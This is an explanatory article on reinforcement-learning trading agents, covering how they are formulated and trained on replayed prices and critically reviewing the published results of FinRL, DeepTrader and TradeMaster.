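# Reinforcement-learning trading agents and their sensitivity to market change and hyperparameter choice

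## How a trading agent learns from past prices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to get higher scores. In trading, the actions are purchases and sales, the scores are gains and losses, and the agent usually trains on recorded prices. Its policy is the rule, now almost always a neural network, that maps what it observes to a trade.

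In *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Sun, Wang and An (2021) credit Moody and Wu with the first attempt to apply reinforcement learning to trading, made in 1997 with artificial price data. Within four years, researchers had also applied it to the S&P stock index and the dollar–pound exchange rate. Later researchers used deep neural networks and worked mostly on stocks, often with daily prices, which are easy to obtain. FinRL, DeepTrader and TradeMaster are well-known research systems of this kind.

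### Trading as a decision process

Researchers usually model trading as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each one affects the situation for the next. It consists of states, actions, a transition rule, rewards and a discount factor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines these for an agent that trades several coins at once, and stock-trading versions are much the same.

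The state is the information the agent uses to make decisions. Gort and colleagues include the cash balance, the number of units of each coin, current prices and a set of technical indicators, which are formulas that compress recent prices and trading volumes into single numbers. With ten coins and six indicators per coin, the state has 1 + 10 + 10 + 60 = 81 numbers. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any useful information about the past. Indicators are one way to include it, but other designs supply past data directly. The currency-trading task in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, supplies the last 60 price changes. The agent in *Beyond Model Capacity* (Lin, Yeh and Kao, 2026) receives 20 days of 70 features for each of 103 Taiwanese stocks.

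An action can be a number of shares to buy or sell, or a set of portfolio weights, meaning the fraction of the money to put in each asset. Gort and colleagues use share quantities, rule out short selling (selling borrowed assets in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), carry out sales before purchases, and drop any purchase that the cash cannot cover. Lin and colleagues use a network that outputs a weight for each stock, and the environment keeps the 15 largest and rescales them to add up to one. Other agents choose from only two or three actions. The agent in *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) chooses each day between a short position, no position and a long one, and the options trader in *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) can only hold or exit.

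The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. Nobody knows this rule for a market, and the agent's only evidence of it is the prices it observes.

The usual reward is the change in the value of the portfolio, less trading costs. If *b* is cash, *h* the holdings, *p* the prices and *v* the value of the account, then

$$v_t = b_t + p_t \cdot h_t, \qquad r_t = v_{t+1} - v_t - c_t,$$

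where the cost *c* is a fixed percentage of the value traded (0.3% for Gort and colleagues). Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *FinRL*, the paper that introduced the system of that name, also offer the logarithm of the growth in value. Logarithms of successive growth factors add up to the logarithm of total growth, which makes this version convenient for money that compounds.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that economists treat it as a fact about a person's patience, whereas in reinforcement learning it is often just a setting the user picks. The choice matters because the discount compounds at every step. Gort and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 0.99 on five-minute prices, and at 0.95 a gain one hour ahead counts for only 54% as much as the same gain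 now.

Putting these together, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\right]$$

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy network, which training changes to make J as large as possible. The expectation averages over the trades the policy might make and the ways the market might move.

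### The replay environment

The agent practises in a replay environment, a simulator that plays back recorded prices and keeps the agent's accounts. Most of these simulators follow a pattern that *Gymnasium* (2024) describes for reinforcement learning in general and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as the present standard. A reset function starts an episode, which is one pass through a stretch of recorded prices. It goes to the first date, puts the starting capital in the account and clears the holdings. A step function then takes the agent's action, updates cash and holdings, looks up the next prices, and returns the new state and a reward. The reward function calculates the reward by comparing the account's value before and after the step. An episode can cover years of daily prices or, in the *Gym4ReaL* currency task, a single day from 8:00 to 18:00, at the end of which the agent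 must close its position.

For example, an agent starts with 1,000 in cash and can trade one stock, priced at 100. It buys 5 shares for 500 and pays a 0.1% fee, or 0.50. The price rises to 102, the agent holds, and the price falls to 99.

| Moment | Price | Cash | Shares | Account value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1,000.00 | 0 | 1,000.00 | |
| After buying 5 shares | 102 | 499.50 | 5 | 1,009.50 | +9.50 |
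| After holding | 99 | 499.50 | 5 | 994.50 | −15.00 |

In the table, the fee comes out of the cash balance, while Gort and colleagues subtract it in the reward formula. Both methods give the same rewards. The rewards add up to −5.50, the account's total loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 9.50 − 14.85 = −5.35.

Had the agent sold at 102, it would have paid a fee of 0.51 and received a reward of −0.51 instead of −15. Over many episodes, training pushes the policy towards that better choice. But the price in this recording always goes from 102 to 99, whatever the agent does. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* explicitly assumes that the agent is a price-taker, whose trades do not move the market. The agent can therefore learn how different trades affect its own costs and holdings, but it never sees a price outside the recording. A large enough network can score well by memorising that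 the price fell after this particular 102.

The method attracts researchers because the agent learns the trading decision itself. The older approach first forecasts the price and then applies a rule for trading on it, and Sun and colleagues stress the gap between these two stages. A forecast of a 0.1% rise may be right on average, yet trading on it loses money if buying and selling again costs 0.2%. Including the fee in the reward closes that gap, because the agent then profits only from trades that earn more than they cost. According to the paper on short straddles, the objective can also account for delayed rewards and for risks that depend on the order of events. Sun and colleagues also claim that such agents have the potential to generalise to any market condition, but the objective above does not require this, since the agent maximises its score on the prices it trains on.

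### How the algorithms learn

Value-based methods estimate the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, usually written Q(s, a), and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes these estimates with a neural network, which is trained to move each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the example, the estimate for holding at 102 would move towards −15 plus the discounted reward the agent expects from 99 onwards. This works when there are few actions to compare. When an action is a set of portfolio weights for a hundred stocks, the agent can't compare every possible action, and finding the best one becomes an optimisation problem in itself.

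Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without estimating action values. The agent samples an action from the probabilities that the policy network outputs, and training raises the probability of actions that were followed by high total rewards. These methods can handle continuous actions such as portfolio weights. However, training is noisy because the total reward after a trade also depends on chance events that came later.

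Actor-critic methods combine value-based and policy-based learning. One network, the actor, chooses trades, while another, the critic, predicts future reward. The actor learns from whether the result was better or worse than the critic predicted. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is close to this basic form. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor outputs a single trade, and the critic is used to work out how to change that trade to increase the predicted reward. TD3 (twin-delayed DDPG) adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two estimates to avoid overestimating reward. SAC (soft actor-critic) also has two critics, and it rewards the agent for keeping its policy somewhat random so that it continues to explore.

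PPO, proximal policy optimization, limits how far each update moves the policy. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and Â the estimate of how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right]$$

With the common choice of ε = 0.2, PPO's objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of an action that worked well once the new policy makes it 20% more likely than the old one did. Sun and colleagues classify PPO as policy-based, while Liu and colleagues classify it as actor-critic. Both labels are reasonable, since the usual versions train a critic alongside the policy.

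Algorithms across these families also differ in which trades they learn from. A2C and PPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from trades the current policy has just made. DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy and reuse a store of old trades, a technique called experience replay, which is unrelated to the replay environment. According to *Mitigating Bias in Low-SNR Financial Reinforcement Learning via Quantum Representations* (2026), trading researchers often prefer on-policy methods for their stability in volatile markets, while off-policy methods need less data and explore more.

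### Judging a trained agent

Besides the prices, a training run depends on its hyperparameters and its seed. Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training and that stay fixed during it, such as the learning rate (the size of each update), the width of the network or the discount factor. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's starting weights and the trades the agent tries while exploring. In principle the same seed should give the same agent, but Lin and colleagues could not reproduce their runs from the seed alone.

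Researchers divide the price record into three periods. They train the agent on the first, compare versions and settings on the second (the validation period), and judge the final choice on the third (the test period). Lin and colleagues trained on 2016 to 2021, validated on 2022 to 2024, and tested on January 2025 to July 2026. The periods are in date order because an agent trained on 2024 prices and tested on 2022 would have learned from prices that came after the test period. A backtest calculates what a strategy would have earned on past data. A result is out-of-sample if it comes from data not used for training or selection.

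Return alone is a poor measure of skill, since it ignores the risk the agent took. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate (what cash earns) by the volatility, that is, the standard deviation of the returns:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - R_f}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Liu and colleagues use this version, but Sun and colleagues leave out the risk-free rate, so Sharpe ratios from different papers are not always comparable. The ratio also does not depend on the order in which gains and losses occur. Maximum drawdown does, because it measures the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a percentage of the peak. In the example, the account drops from 1,009.50 to 994.50, a drawdown of 1.5%.

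Turnover is the share of the portfolio that the agent trades in a given period, and it determines trading costs. Buying shares worth 500 from an account of 1,000 is a turnover of one half. Lin and colleagues add up the sizes of the changes in all the weights, including cash, which gives 1 for this trade, and then halve that sum to get the one-sided figure. Turnover figures in different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same trades.

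Whether an agent's return looks good depends on the baseline it is compared with. Buy-and-hold means buying once and never trading again. An equal-weight portfolio gives every asset the same share of the money, which takes regular trading as prices drift. In the test period of Lin and colleagues, buying equal amounts of all 103 stocks and holding them returned 240.1% after costs, while resetting the portfolio to equal weights every day returned 218.1%, so an agent that made 230% would have beaten only the second. Papers also use the names differently. What Gort and colleagues call their equal-weight strategy divides the cash equally at the start and leaves it there, which is buy-and-hold in the sense used here. It lost 48% over their test period, May and June 2022, so an agent that lost 40% would still have beaten it.

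### Why markets are hard to learn from

The signal in stock returns is weak. *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?* (Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz, 2020) puts the expected return of an average single stock at about 5% a year above cash, and its volatility at nearly 40%. That is an expected gain of roughly 0.02% per trading day, against typical daily swings of 2.5%. At those figures it would take 256 years of returns before the average stood two standard errors above zero. The agent can therefore learn almost nothing from the reward of −15 in the example about whether buying was a mistake. Trading costs can also cancel the expected gain. An agent that sells a tenth of its portfolio every day and puts the proceeds into other stocks, at a fee of 0.1% on each trade, pays about 5% a year in fees.

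Israel and colleagues argue that prices are hard to predict because traders who can foresee a rise buy until the price has risen. After that, prices move mostly on news that no one foresaw. Some predictability remains because costs, risk and regulation stop people from using all they know, but easy profits disappear quickly.

A trading agent also has only one recorded market history to learn from. Reinforcement learning's famous successes came in settings where researchers could produce as much experience as they liked. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Rawat cites, trained on 1.5 million games against itself. Developers of a self-driving car can send it out for another 100,000 miles. But Israel and colleagues note that the only way to get more data on market returns is to wait. Lin and colleagues ran 1,200 training episodes, but all of them used the same 1,468 trading days. Including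 more assets does not provide proportionally more information, because assets move together. In the 100 standard stock portfolios that Israel and colleagues examined, the average correlation between pairs was 71%, and three common factors accounted for at least 80% of the joint variation.

The market also changes while the agent is learning. Once a profitable pattern becomes widely known, more people trade on it and it fades. Israel and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where cats do not start turning into dogs when a classifier gets good at recognising them. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) reports a consensus that the predictability of returns depends on the regime, a stretch of time in which a market behaves in a roughly constant way. The decision process above has a single transition rule that never changes, which gives an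 agent no incentive to prepare for a regime missing from its training data. For example, the seller of a short straddle makes small gains most of the time and occasionally takes a very large loss, so an agent trained only on quiet years would see the gains but not the loss.

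## How FinRL, DeepTrader and TradeMaster are built and trained

FinRL (2020) is a software library for building agents, DeepTrader (2021) is a single agent, and TradeMaster (2023) is a platform that packages many agents, including DeepTrader, with data and a benchmark. All three predate the regular use of language models in automated trading research, and newer systems have partly replaced them. They all use the training on recorded prices described above, but they differ in the data, the reward, and how their makers chose settings and judged results.

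### FinRL

Liu and colleagues released FinRL in 2020 to spare beginners the error-prone work of programming a trading agent from scratch, and described a fuller version a year later. The library has three layers, and each uses the one below it.

The bottom layer, the environment, replays market data. It supplies prices for Bitcoin and for the stocks in six indices, including the Dow Jones and Hong Kong's Hang Seng, and it accepts users' own data. Users set the trading fee as a flat amount or a percentage, and can add the gap between buying and selling prices. According to Liu and colleagues, 0.1% and 0.2% are the most common fee rates.

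The environment can also overrule the agent. FinRL calculates a turbulence index for each moment of trading:

$$\text{turbulence}_t = (y_t - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (y_t - \mu)$$

Here *y* is the list of returns on all the stocks, μ is the list of their historical averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the returns vary together. For a single stock, the index is the squared distance from the average return, measured in standard deviations. A 10% fall in a stock with a typical daily swing of 2.5% gives an index of 16. With many stocks, the index also rises when stocks that usually move together move differently. When the index passes a threshold, the agent stops trading until it falls back; in the 2020 version, the agent stopped buying and gradually sold what it held. A person sets the rule and the threshold, rather than the agent learning them.

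FinRL's middle layer holds the algorithms: DQN, A2C, PPO, DDPG, TD3, SAC and some variants. They come from three existing libraries, including Stable-Baselines3. Training takes four commands, which build the environment, attach an agent to it, select an algorithm and its hyperparameters (`get_model`), and run the training (`train_model`). If the user gives `get_model` only an algorithm's name, FinRL uses its default hyperparameters. Liu and colleagues describe the defaults as fine-tuned, but their paper does not list the values.

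Any setting that neither the user nor FinRL specifies takes the default of the underlying library. In Stable-Baselines3, A2C defaults to a learning rate of 0.0007, a discount factor of 0.99 and an update every 5 steps, according to a reply to Samuel's question *stable baselines 3 default parameters* on a programmers' forum. On daily prices, an agent with these settings updates its policy once per trading week and gives half weight to a reward 69 trading days away, or just over three months. On five-minute prices, it gives half weight to a reward less than six hours away. Stable-Baselines3 is a general-purpose library, so its defaults can't suit both cases, and a beginner may not realize that keeping them is a choice.

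The top layer consists of ready-made tasks with tutorials, such as trading the 30 Dow stocks or a basket of cryptocurrencies.

In the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues divided the price record into training, validation and test periods and tuned only on the validation data. The 2021 paper replaces this with a pipeline of training, testing and trading. The user trains an agent on one window and evaluates it on the next, adjusting the hyperparameters as often as they like. The agent then trades in a third window, using live prices and sending orders to a broker. The windows then move forward by a period the user chooses, such as a month, a quarter or a year, and the process repeats.

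Liu and colleagues justify the change by arguing that every backtest differs from real trading and that only live orders can close the gap. The argument is fair, but the change makes the "testing" window what other researchers call a validation window. One of the tutorials says users can tune during the testing period to improve performance, so a return from that window is out-of-sample only if nobody tuned on it.

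The paper's main stock benchmark has training and testing periods but no trading window. Liu and colleagues trained agents on daily prices of the Dow stocks from January 2009 to June 2020 and tested them from July 2020 to June 2021, starting with $1 million. They do not state the trading fee.

| July 2020 to June 2021 | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 46.65% | 2.24 | 7.59% |
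| PPO | 41.90% | 2.23 | 9.41% |
| DDPG | 40.34% | 2.05 | 8.10% |
| Dow Jones index | 32.84% | 2.02 | 8.93% |
| Minimum-variance portfolio | 24.10% | 1.98 | 6.97% |

An ensemble of the three agents returned 52.61%, more than any of them alone. All these results come from one year in which the market rose strongly. A Sharpe ratio estimated from a single year of returns has an error of about 1 in either direction. Even if an agent's returns were 90% correlated with the index, the error in the difference between their ratios would be about 0.45, so none of the single agents' leads over the index's 2.02 means much. When the agents chose portfolio weights instead of numbers of shares, PPO's return fell from 41.90% to 36.17% and A2C's from 46.65% to 42.57%.

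The paper's cryptocurrency result needs correcting. Liu and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 20 days of five-minute prices in October 2021 and tested it on the next ten days. They report cumulative returns of 103% for the agent, 99% for an equal-weight portfolio and 93% for holding Bitcoin, but Bitcoin's price fell over those ten days. The figures make sense as final values in percent of the starting value, which means that the agent gained about 3%, the equal-weight portfolio lost 1% and Bitcoin lost 7%.

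The 2020 paper has a harder test because its test period, January 2019 to September 2020, includes the Covid crash. TD3 returned 21.40% a year against 10.61% for the Dow, and its maximum drawdown was 11.52% against 37.01%. The turbulence rule is designed for such crashes, and Liu and colleagues do not compare the agents with and without it, so the learned policy may have contributed little to the smaller drawdown.

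### The FinRL Contests and FinRL-X

Wang, Holzer and colleagues (2025) later published a FinRL benchmark with its dates, fee and settings all stated. In *FinRL Contests*, they ran their own agents on the 30 Dow stocks from January 2021 to December 1, 2023, with a 0.1% fee on every purchase and sale. Each agent trained on 30 days of prices, validated for 5 days, traded for 5 days, and then started again with the windows moved forward. The policy networks had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and the learning rate was 0.0003. The paper also describes three public competitions held from 2023 to 2025, which drew 46, 21 and 85 teams.

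Over the whole period, PPO returned 63.37%, DDPG 63.19% and SAC 50.62%, while the Dow rose 18.95%. PPO's drawdown was 9.96%, less than half the Dow's.

This is a large margin for agents trained on so little data. With ten indicators for each of 30 stocks, the state has 361 numbers, so the network's first layer alone has more than 23,000 weights, all trained on 30 days of prices. Wang and colleagues call reinforcement-learning policies unstable and sensitive to hyperparameters, market noise and seeds, yet they publish a single figure for each agent. An ensemble of 30 agents, ten of each type, returned 46.89%, less than any of the three agents on its own, which suggests that the single runs may have been lucky. The extra term that pushes ensemble members to differ from each other may also have lowered their returns.

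Parallel simulation is the technical advance of the contests. Wang and colleagues run up to 2,048 copies of the replay environment side by side on one graphics processor, which collects about 227,000 steps a second, some 1,650 times as many as a single copy. At that rate, the agent goes through the two years of daily Dow prices in their speed test about 450 times a second. Trying more trades makes the estimate of each policy update less noisy, but it doesn't add to the limited market history.

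The competition results were weaker than the organisers' own benchmark results. In 2023, participants could train on Dow prices from July 2010 onwards, and the organisers judged the agents on two short periods, one of them after the submission deadline. Over the first 15 trading days, the top three teams earned 1.05%, 2.35% and 3.50% while the Dow rose 5.42%. Over the next six, they earned between −0.05% and 0.04% while the Dow rose 0.80%. Wang and colleagues credit the winners with better control of risk, but an agent that kept most of its money in cash would have had the same low returns and small drawdowns. They concede that generalising to unseen markets "remains a challenge" and note that the published Sharpe ratios for this task are wrong.

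The 2025 stock task had a much longer test, from 2019 to 2023, on the stocks of the Nasdaq-100. Teams could add signals that a language model extracts from financial news. The team Otago Alpha used a PPO agent with an extra feature from the options market and returned 191.14%, against 164.52% for the index. Wang and colleagues list its Sharpe ratio as 1.08 and the index's as 0.0558. These can't be on the same scale, and the index's figure is almost certainly daily. Multiplying it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives 0.89. Another team's plain PPO agent had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.07 and returned 204.51%, against 163.88% for the same team's more elaborate scheme for switching between agents. The agent with the highest return, 342.65%, had at one point lost 92% of its peak value. Prices for 2019 to 2023 were public well before the contest and teams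 could use outside data, so this was a weaker test than the weeks after the 2023 deadline.

The winner of the 2024 Bitcoin task returned 0.23% and the winner of the 2025 task returned −0.05%, both over the same two days of April 2021. Bitcoin fell 7.35% in that time, so both did better than holding it, but only the 2024 winner made a profit.

FinRL now has a successor, *FinRL-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers stock selection, allocation, timing, risk limits and sending orders to a broker. Its parts pass each other portfolio weights, so users can replace any part without changing the rest. Reinforcement learning is one way to set the allocation, alongside fixed rules and language-model readings of news sentiment. The AI4Finance Foundation, which maintains both projects, advises new users to start with FinRL-X if they are building modern or production-oriented systems.

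### DeepTrader

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) objected in *DeepTrader* that earlier agents considered individual stocks but ignored the overall state of the market. Their agent uses one network to rank the stocks and another to set how much of the portfolio goes into short positions.

The ranking network is the asset scoring unit. It takes recent indicators for every stock and passes them through a stack of blocks, each of which does its work in several steps:

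1. A temporal convolution slides a filter along each stock's history. The filter skips days at regular intervals, so it can cover a long stretch with few weights.
2. An attention step calculates, from the current data, how much each stock's recent pattern should count for each other stock.
3. A graph convolution mixes each stock's signal with those of related stocks. By default, stocks are related if they belong to the same industry.

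The result is a score between 0 and 1 for each stock. The agent buys the stocks with the highest scores and sells short the same number with the lowest. Among the stocks it buys, one with score *v* gets a weight proportional to *e* to the power *v*. Scores differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another. The agent's results therefore depend much more on which stocks it picks than on how it sizes the positions.

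The market scoring unit uses a long short-term memory network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward. Its inputs are indicators of the whole market, such as index levels and the number of stocks that are rising or falling, and its outputs are a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In training, the agent draws a random number from the normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, so that it tries different values. In testing, it uses μ. The result, clipped to between 0 and 1, is ρ, the share of the funds that goes into short positions.

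Both units train together, on a joint objective. Its gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_{\tau}\left[\;\sum_t \nabla \log\left(y_t \cdot w_t\right) \;+\; \iota \sum_t R_t\, \nabla \log \pi^m(\tilde\rho_t)\right]$$

The outer sum runs over episodes τ. In the first term, *y* holds each stock's price at the end of the period divided by its price at the start, and *w* holds the portfolio weights that the scores imply. Their product is the portfolio's growth, so this term is based on the same logarithmic reward that FinRL offers. The second term is for the market unit, where π^m is the probability of the sampled value ρ̃ and the reward *R* is the negative of the maximum drawdown. The update makes values of ρ̃ more likely when smaller drawdowns followed them.

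The asset unit hardly needs trial and error, because in a replay of fixed prices, training can calculate directly how a small change in each weight would have changed the profit. This is close to ordinary curve-fitting on past prices. Only the market unit learns by trial and error. The weight ι sets how fast it learns compared with the asset unit. Because the units have separate network weights, ι does not balance profit against drawdown inside one network. At ι = 0, the market unit would stay in its initial state.

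For the Dow Jones test, Wang and colleagues trained the agent on data from 1971 to 1999 and tested it on data from 2000 to 2018. They compared it with buy-and-hold and with two earlier reinforcement-learning agents, EIIE and AlphaStock. They also tested the agent without its market unit, and with the unit trained on rewards other than drawdown. The Calmar ratio in the table is the annual return divided by the maximum drawdown.

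| Dow Jones, 2000 to 2018 | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 4.17% | 49.93% | 0.264 |
| EIIE | 9.96% | 45.98% | 0.537 |
| AlphaStock | 9.13% | 26.66% | 0.579 |
| DeepTrader without the market unit | 11.49% | 31.24% | 0.638 |
| DeepTrader, rewarded for low drawdown | 12.35% | 22.61% | 0.718 |
| DeepTrader, rewarded for the Calmar ratio | 12.02% | 31.10% | 0.648 |
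| DeepTrader, rewarded for the Sharpe ratio | 14.36% | 46.06% | 0.700 |
| DeepTrader, rewarded for return | 15.60% | 45.52% | 0.766 |

Adding the market unit with its usual reward cut the drawdown from 31.24% to 22.61% and slightly raised the return. Rewarding the unit for return instead doubled the drawdown to 45.52%, worse than with no market unit. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the general rise of the market, which in most periods lets the unit earn more by keeping ρ low than it can save by raising it. The choice of reward, which a person makes before training, therefore changed the drawdown more than adding the market unit did.

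Two agents scored lower on the ratio they were trained to maximise than an agent trained on a different reward. The agent trained for the Sharpe ratio had a lower Sharpe ratio than the agent trained for return, and the agent trained for the Calmar ratio had a Calmar ratio of 0.387, against 0.546 for the agent trained on drawdown. A policy that maximises a ratio on prices from 1971 to 1999 need not maximise it after 2000, but the gaps might also come from chance differences between training runs. The main text gives one figure per variant and doesn't state the number of seeds, so there is no way to tell.

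The paper's main example is the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. DeepTrader kept ρ mostly above 0.5 while the market fell and mostly below 0.5 while it recovered, as its designers intended. The agent had trained on no data later than 1999, but its training period included two earlier collapses, the long fall of 1973 and 1974 and the crash of October 1987.

DeepTrader returned 21.85% a year on Hong Kong stocks in tests from 2007 to 2019, against 4.53% for buy-and-hold. Wang and colleagues could not use short positions on mainland Chinese stocks, so they left out the market unit there. Without it, the agent returned 35.67% a year from 2013 to 2019, against 10.49% for buy-and-hold.

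The paper splits its data into training and test periods with no validation period, so every comparison between variants uses the test data. This matters because the variants' results differ so much. Replacing the industry graph with a causal graph, which an algorithm estimated from the data, raised the return to 13.37% and cut the drawdown to 18.58%. A graph of partial correlations gave a return of 10.46% and a drawdown of 31.53%. To their credit, Wang and colleagues kept the industry graph for their headline result, although the causal graph did better. However, the main text does not explain how they chose the network sizes, the learning rate or ι.

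The DeepTrader paper also gives no trading cost, and the growth formula above has no term for one. In the paper's trading procedure, the agent begins each period by selling every stock it owns and buying back every stock it has borrowed. If the period were a month and the fee were 0.1% per trade, selling and rebuying the long side alone would cost about 2.4% a year. The real cost would be lower because a broker would cancel out trades that undo each other, but DeepTrader's lead over AlphaStock is only about 3 percentage points a year.

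### TradeMaster

By 2023, researchers had published many trading agents with incompatible tests. Sun, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *TradeMaster*, built a platform on which anyone could run them under the same conditions. It has six modules:

- The data module holds 13 datasets, from 10 years of daily Dow prices to two weeks of Bitcoin prices by the minute.
- The preprocessing module cleans the data, fills gaps and calculates features.
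- The simulator offers replay environments for six tasks, including portfolio management, trading within a single day, and splitting a large order into small ones.
- The algorithm module contains nine general-purpose algorithms, such as PPO and TD3, and seven designed for trading, including DeepTrader and EIIE.
- The evaluation module calculates measures of profit, risk and variety, most of them from PRUDEX-Compass, an earlier project by members of the same group.
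- The interface module includes a website where users can train an agent by clicking buttons.

The platform also has tools that search for hyperparameters and features automatically. When Sun and colleagues tested the feature search on two algorithms, PPO's return rose from 16.42% to 16.60% and SARL's from 17.05% to 17.49%. Both changes are well within the variation between runs, so they are not evidence that the extra features help.

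For their main benchmark, Sun and colleagues used daily prices of 29 Dow stocks from 2012 to 2021 and tested each algorithm separately on 2019, 2020 and 2021. The agent trained on data from 2012 until a year before the test year began, and the year in between was used for validation. They normalised the training, validation and test periods each with its own average, so the test features drew on prices from later in the test period.

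The researchers took initial hyperparameters from each method's original code or from other open-source trading libraries. They then searched a grid of 36 combinations of three batch sizes (the number of recorded steps used in each update), three network widths and four learning rates. They trained five agents with different seeds for 10 passes through the data and averaged the results. They found no public code for EIIE or for IMIT, an agent that imitates types of investors, so they wrote their own versions from the papers.

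Over the three years, seven of the eight algorithms earned between 49.66% and 57.15%, and IMIT lost 4.95%. Those averages have no measure of spread, but *TradeMaster Appendix* (Sun, Qin and colleagues) gives the returns for each year, with the standard deviation across the five seeds. In the table, SARL is a trading algorithm that adds a forecast of price movements to the state, and PG is the basic policy-gradient method.

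| Algorithm | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 22.57 ± 0.09% | 8.77 ± 0.12% | 17.88 ± 0.08% | 57.15% |
| DDPG | 22.51 ± 0.12% | 8.68 ± 0.15% | 17.88 ± 0.12% | 56.95% |
| SARL | 19.96 ± 4.19% | 11.48 ± 2.14% | 13.75 ± 1.94% | 52.13% |
| A2C | 20.95 ± 0.21% | 7.78 ± 0.26% | 16.54 ± 0.13% | 51.92% |
| PG | 20.90 ± 0.08% | 7.40 ± 0.24% | 16.42 ± 0.20% | 51.17% |
| PPO | 20.99 ± 0.09% | 7.10 ± 0.38% | 16.52 ± 0.20% | 50.99% |
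| EIIE | 19.11 ± 0.04% | 9.69 ± 0.14% | 14.55 ± 0.10% | 49.66% |
| IMIT | −2.84 ± 8.44% | −13.69 ± 4.06% | 12.40 ± 4.98% | −4.95% |

The spreads between seeds show that TD3's lead over PPO was not due to lucky seeds. TD3 beat PPO by more than a point in every year, and neither varied by more than 0.4 points between seeds. SARL's results varied much more between seeds, so its place in the middle of the table means little. But the spreads measure only the randomness in training. All five seeds of each algorithm were run on the same three years, so their agreement is no evidence that TD3 would beat PPO in a fourth.

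The main table also lacks a buy-and-hold row. The Dow Jones index rose 22.3%, 7.2% and 18.7% in those years, or 55.8% in total, before dividends. TD3's and DDPG's returns were very close to the index's in each year.

Sun and colleagues use entropy to measure how evenly a portfolio spreads its money. EIIE scored 3.37 in every test year, with a deviation of 0.01. The maximum entropy for 29 stocks is the natural logarithm of 29, or 3.367, so EIIE, though listed as a learning algorithm, almost certainly held the same amount of every stock throughout. The formula in the appendix adds an exponential, which would make 3.37 mean that EIIE held little more than three stocks, but this seems unlikely because its volatility was the lowest of the eight. Compared with the equal-weight portfolio, TD3 earned about 1.6% a year more and PPO about 0.3% more.

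The seven algorithms probably all held broad baskets of large American stocks in three rising years and earned similar returns from the market's rise, so their near-tie does not show that they found equally good strategies. EIIE may have learned that equal weights are best, or it may never have moved away from its starting point, and its return is the same in both cases. IMIT, the exception, had an entropy of only 1.09 in 2019, which is what three equal holdings would give. Sun and colleagues suggest that a lack of good data on how professional investors behave hurt its performance.

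Results from 2020, the year of the Covid crash, support this reading. All seven of the better algorithms had maximum drawdowns between 30.86% and 32.49%, including 32.36% for TD3 and 32.37% for DDPG. In the first FinRL paper, which covered the same crash with the same kind of stocks, the drawdowns were only 11.52% for TD3 and 13.72% for DDPG. Because the same algorithms had such different drawdowns on the two platforms, the algorithms themselves don't explain the difference. FinRL's turbulence rule is the most likely cause, though the two teams also trained on different data with different settings.

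*FinWorld* (2026), a later platform from some of TradeMaster's developers, emphasises using reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models and the agents built on them.

### Retraining and the choice of settings

Sun and colleagues write that trading agents have many hyperparameters that need tuning, and that regular retraining on recent data is "unavoidable due to the significant temporal distribution shift of financial markets", meaning that the statistical behaviour of prices changes between training and use. They consider both tasks too difficult for most non-expert users, so they automated part of the tuning. The other systems handle tuning and retraining very differently.

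| System | Training data for one agent | Retraining | How its makers chose settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinRL (2021) | 11.5 years in the Dow benchmark | monthly, quarterly, yearly or as the user specifies | defaults, which users can tune on the test window |
| FinRL Contests benchmark | 30 days | every 5 days | one learning rate and network size throughout |
| DeepTrader | 29 years for the Dow | one training period for a 19-year test | not stated in the main text |
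| TradeMaster | 6 to 8 years | once per test year | published values, then a 36-point grid |

FinRL's pipeline for paper trading (trading at live prices with imaginary money) retrains most often of all. The contest organisers train an agent, validate it on the following days, and adjust the hyperparameters. They then use the new settings to train again on the training and validation days together, let the new agent trade for one day, and start over. This uses the newest prices, which is sensible if markets change quickly. But the agent that trades comes from a new training run on different data, so it has not been validated. If results vary from run to run, a good validation score for the first agent is weak evidence that the second will do well.

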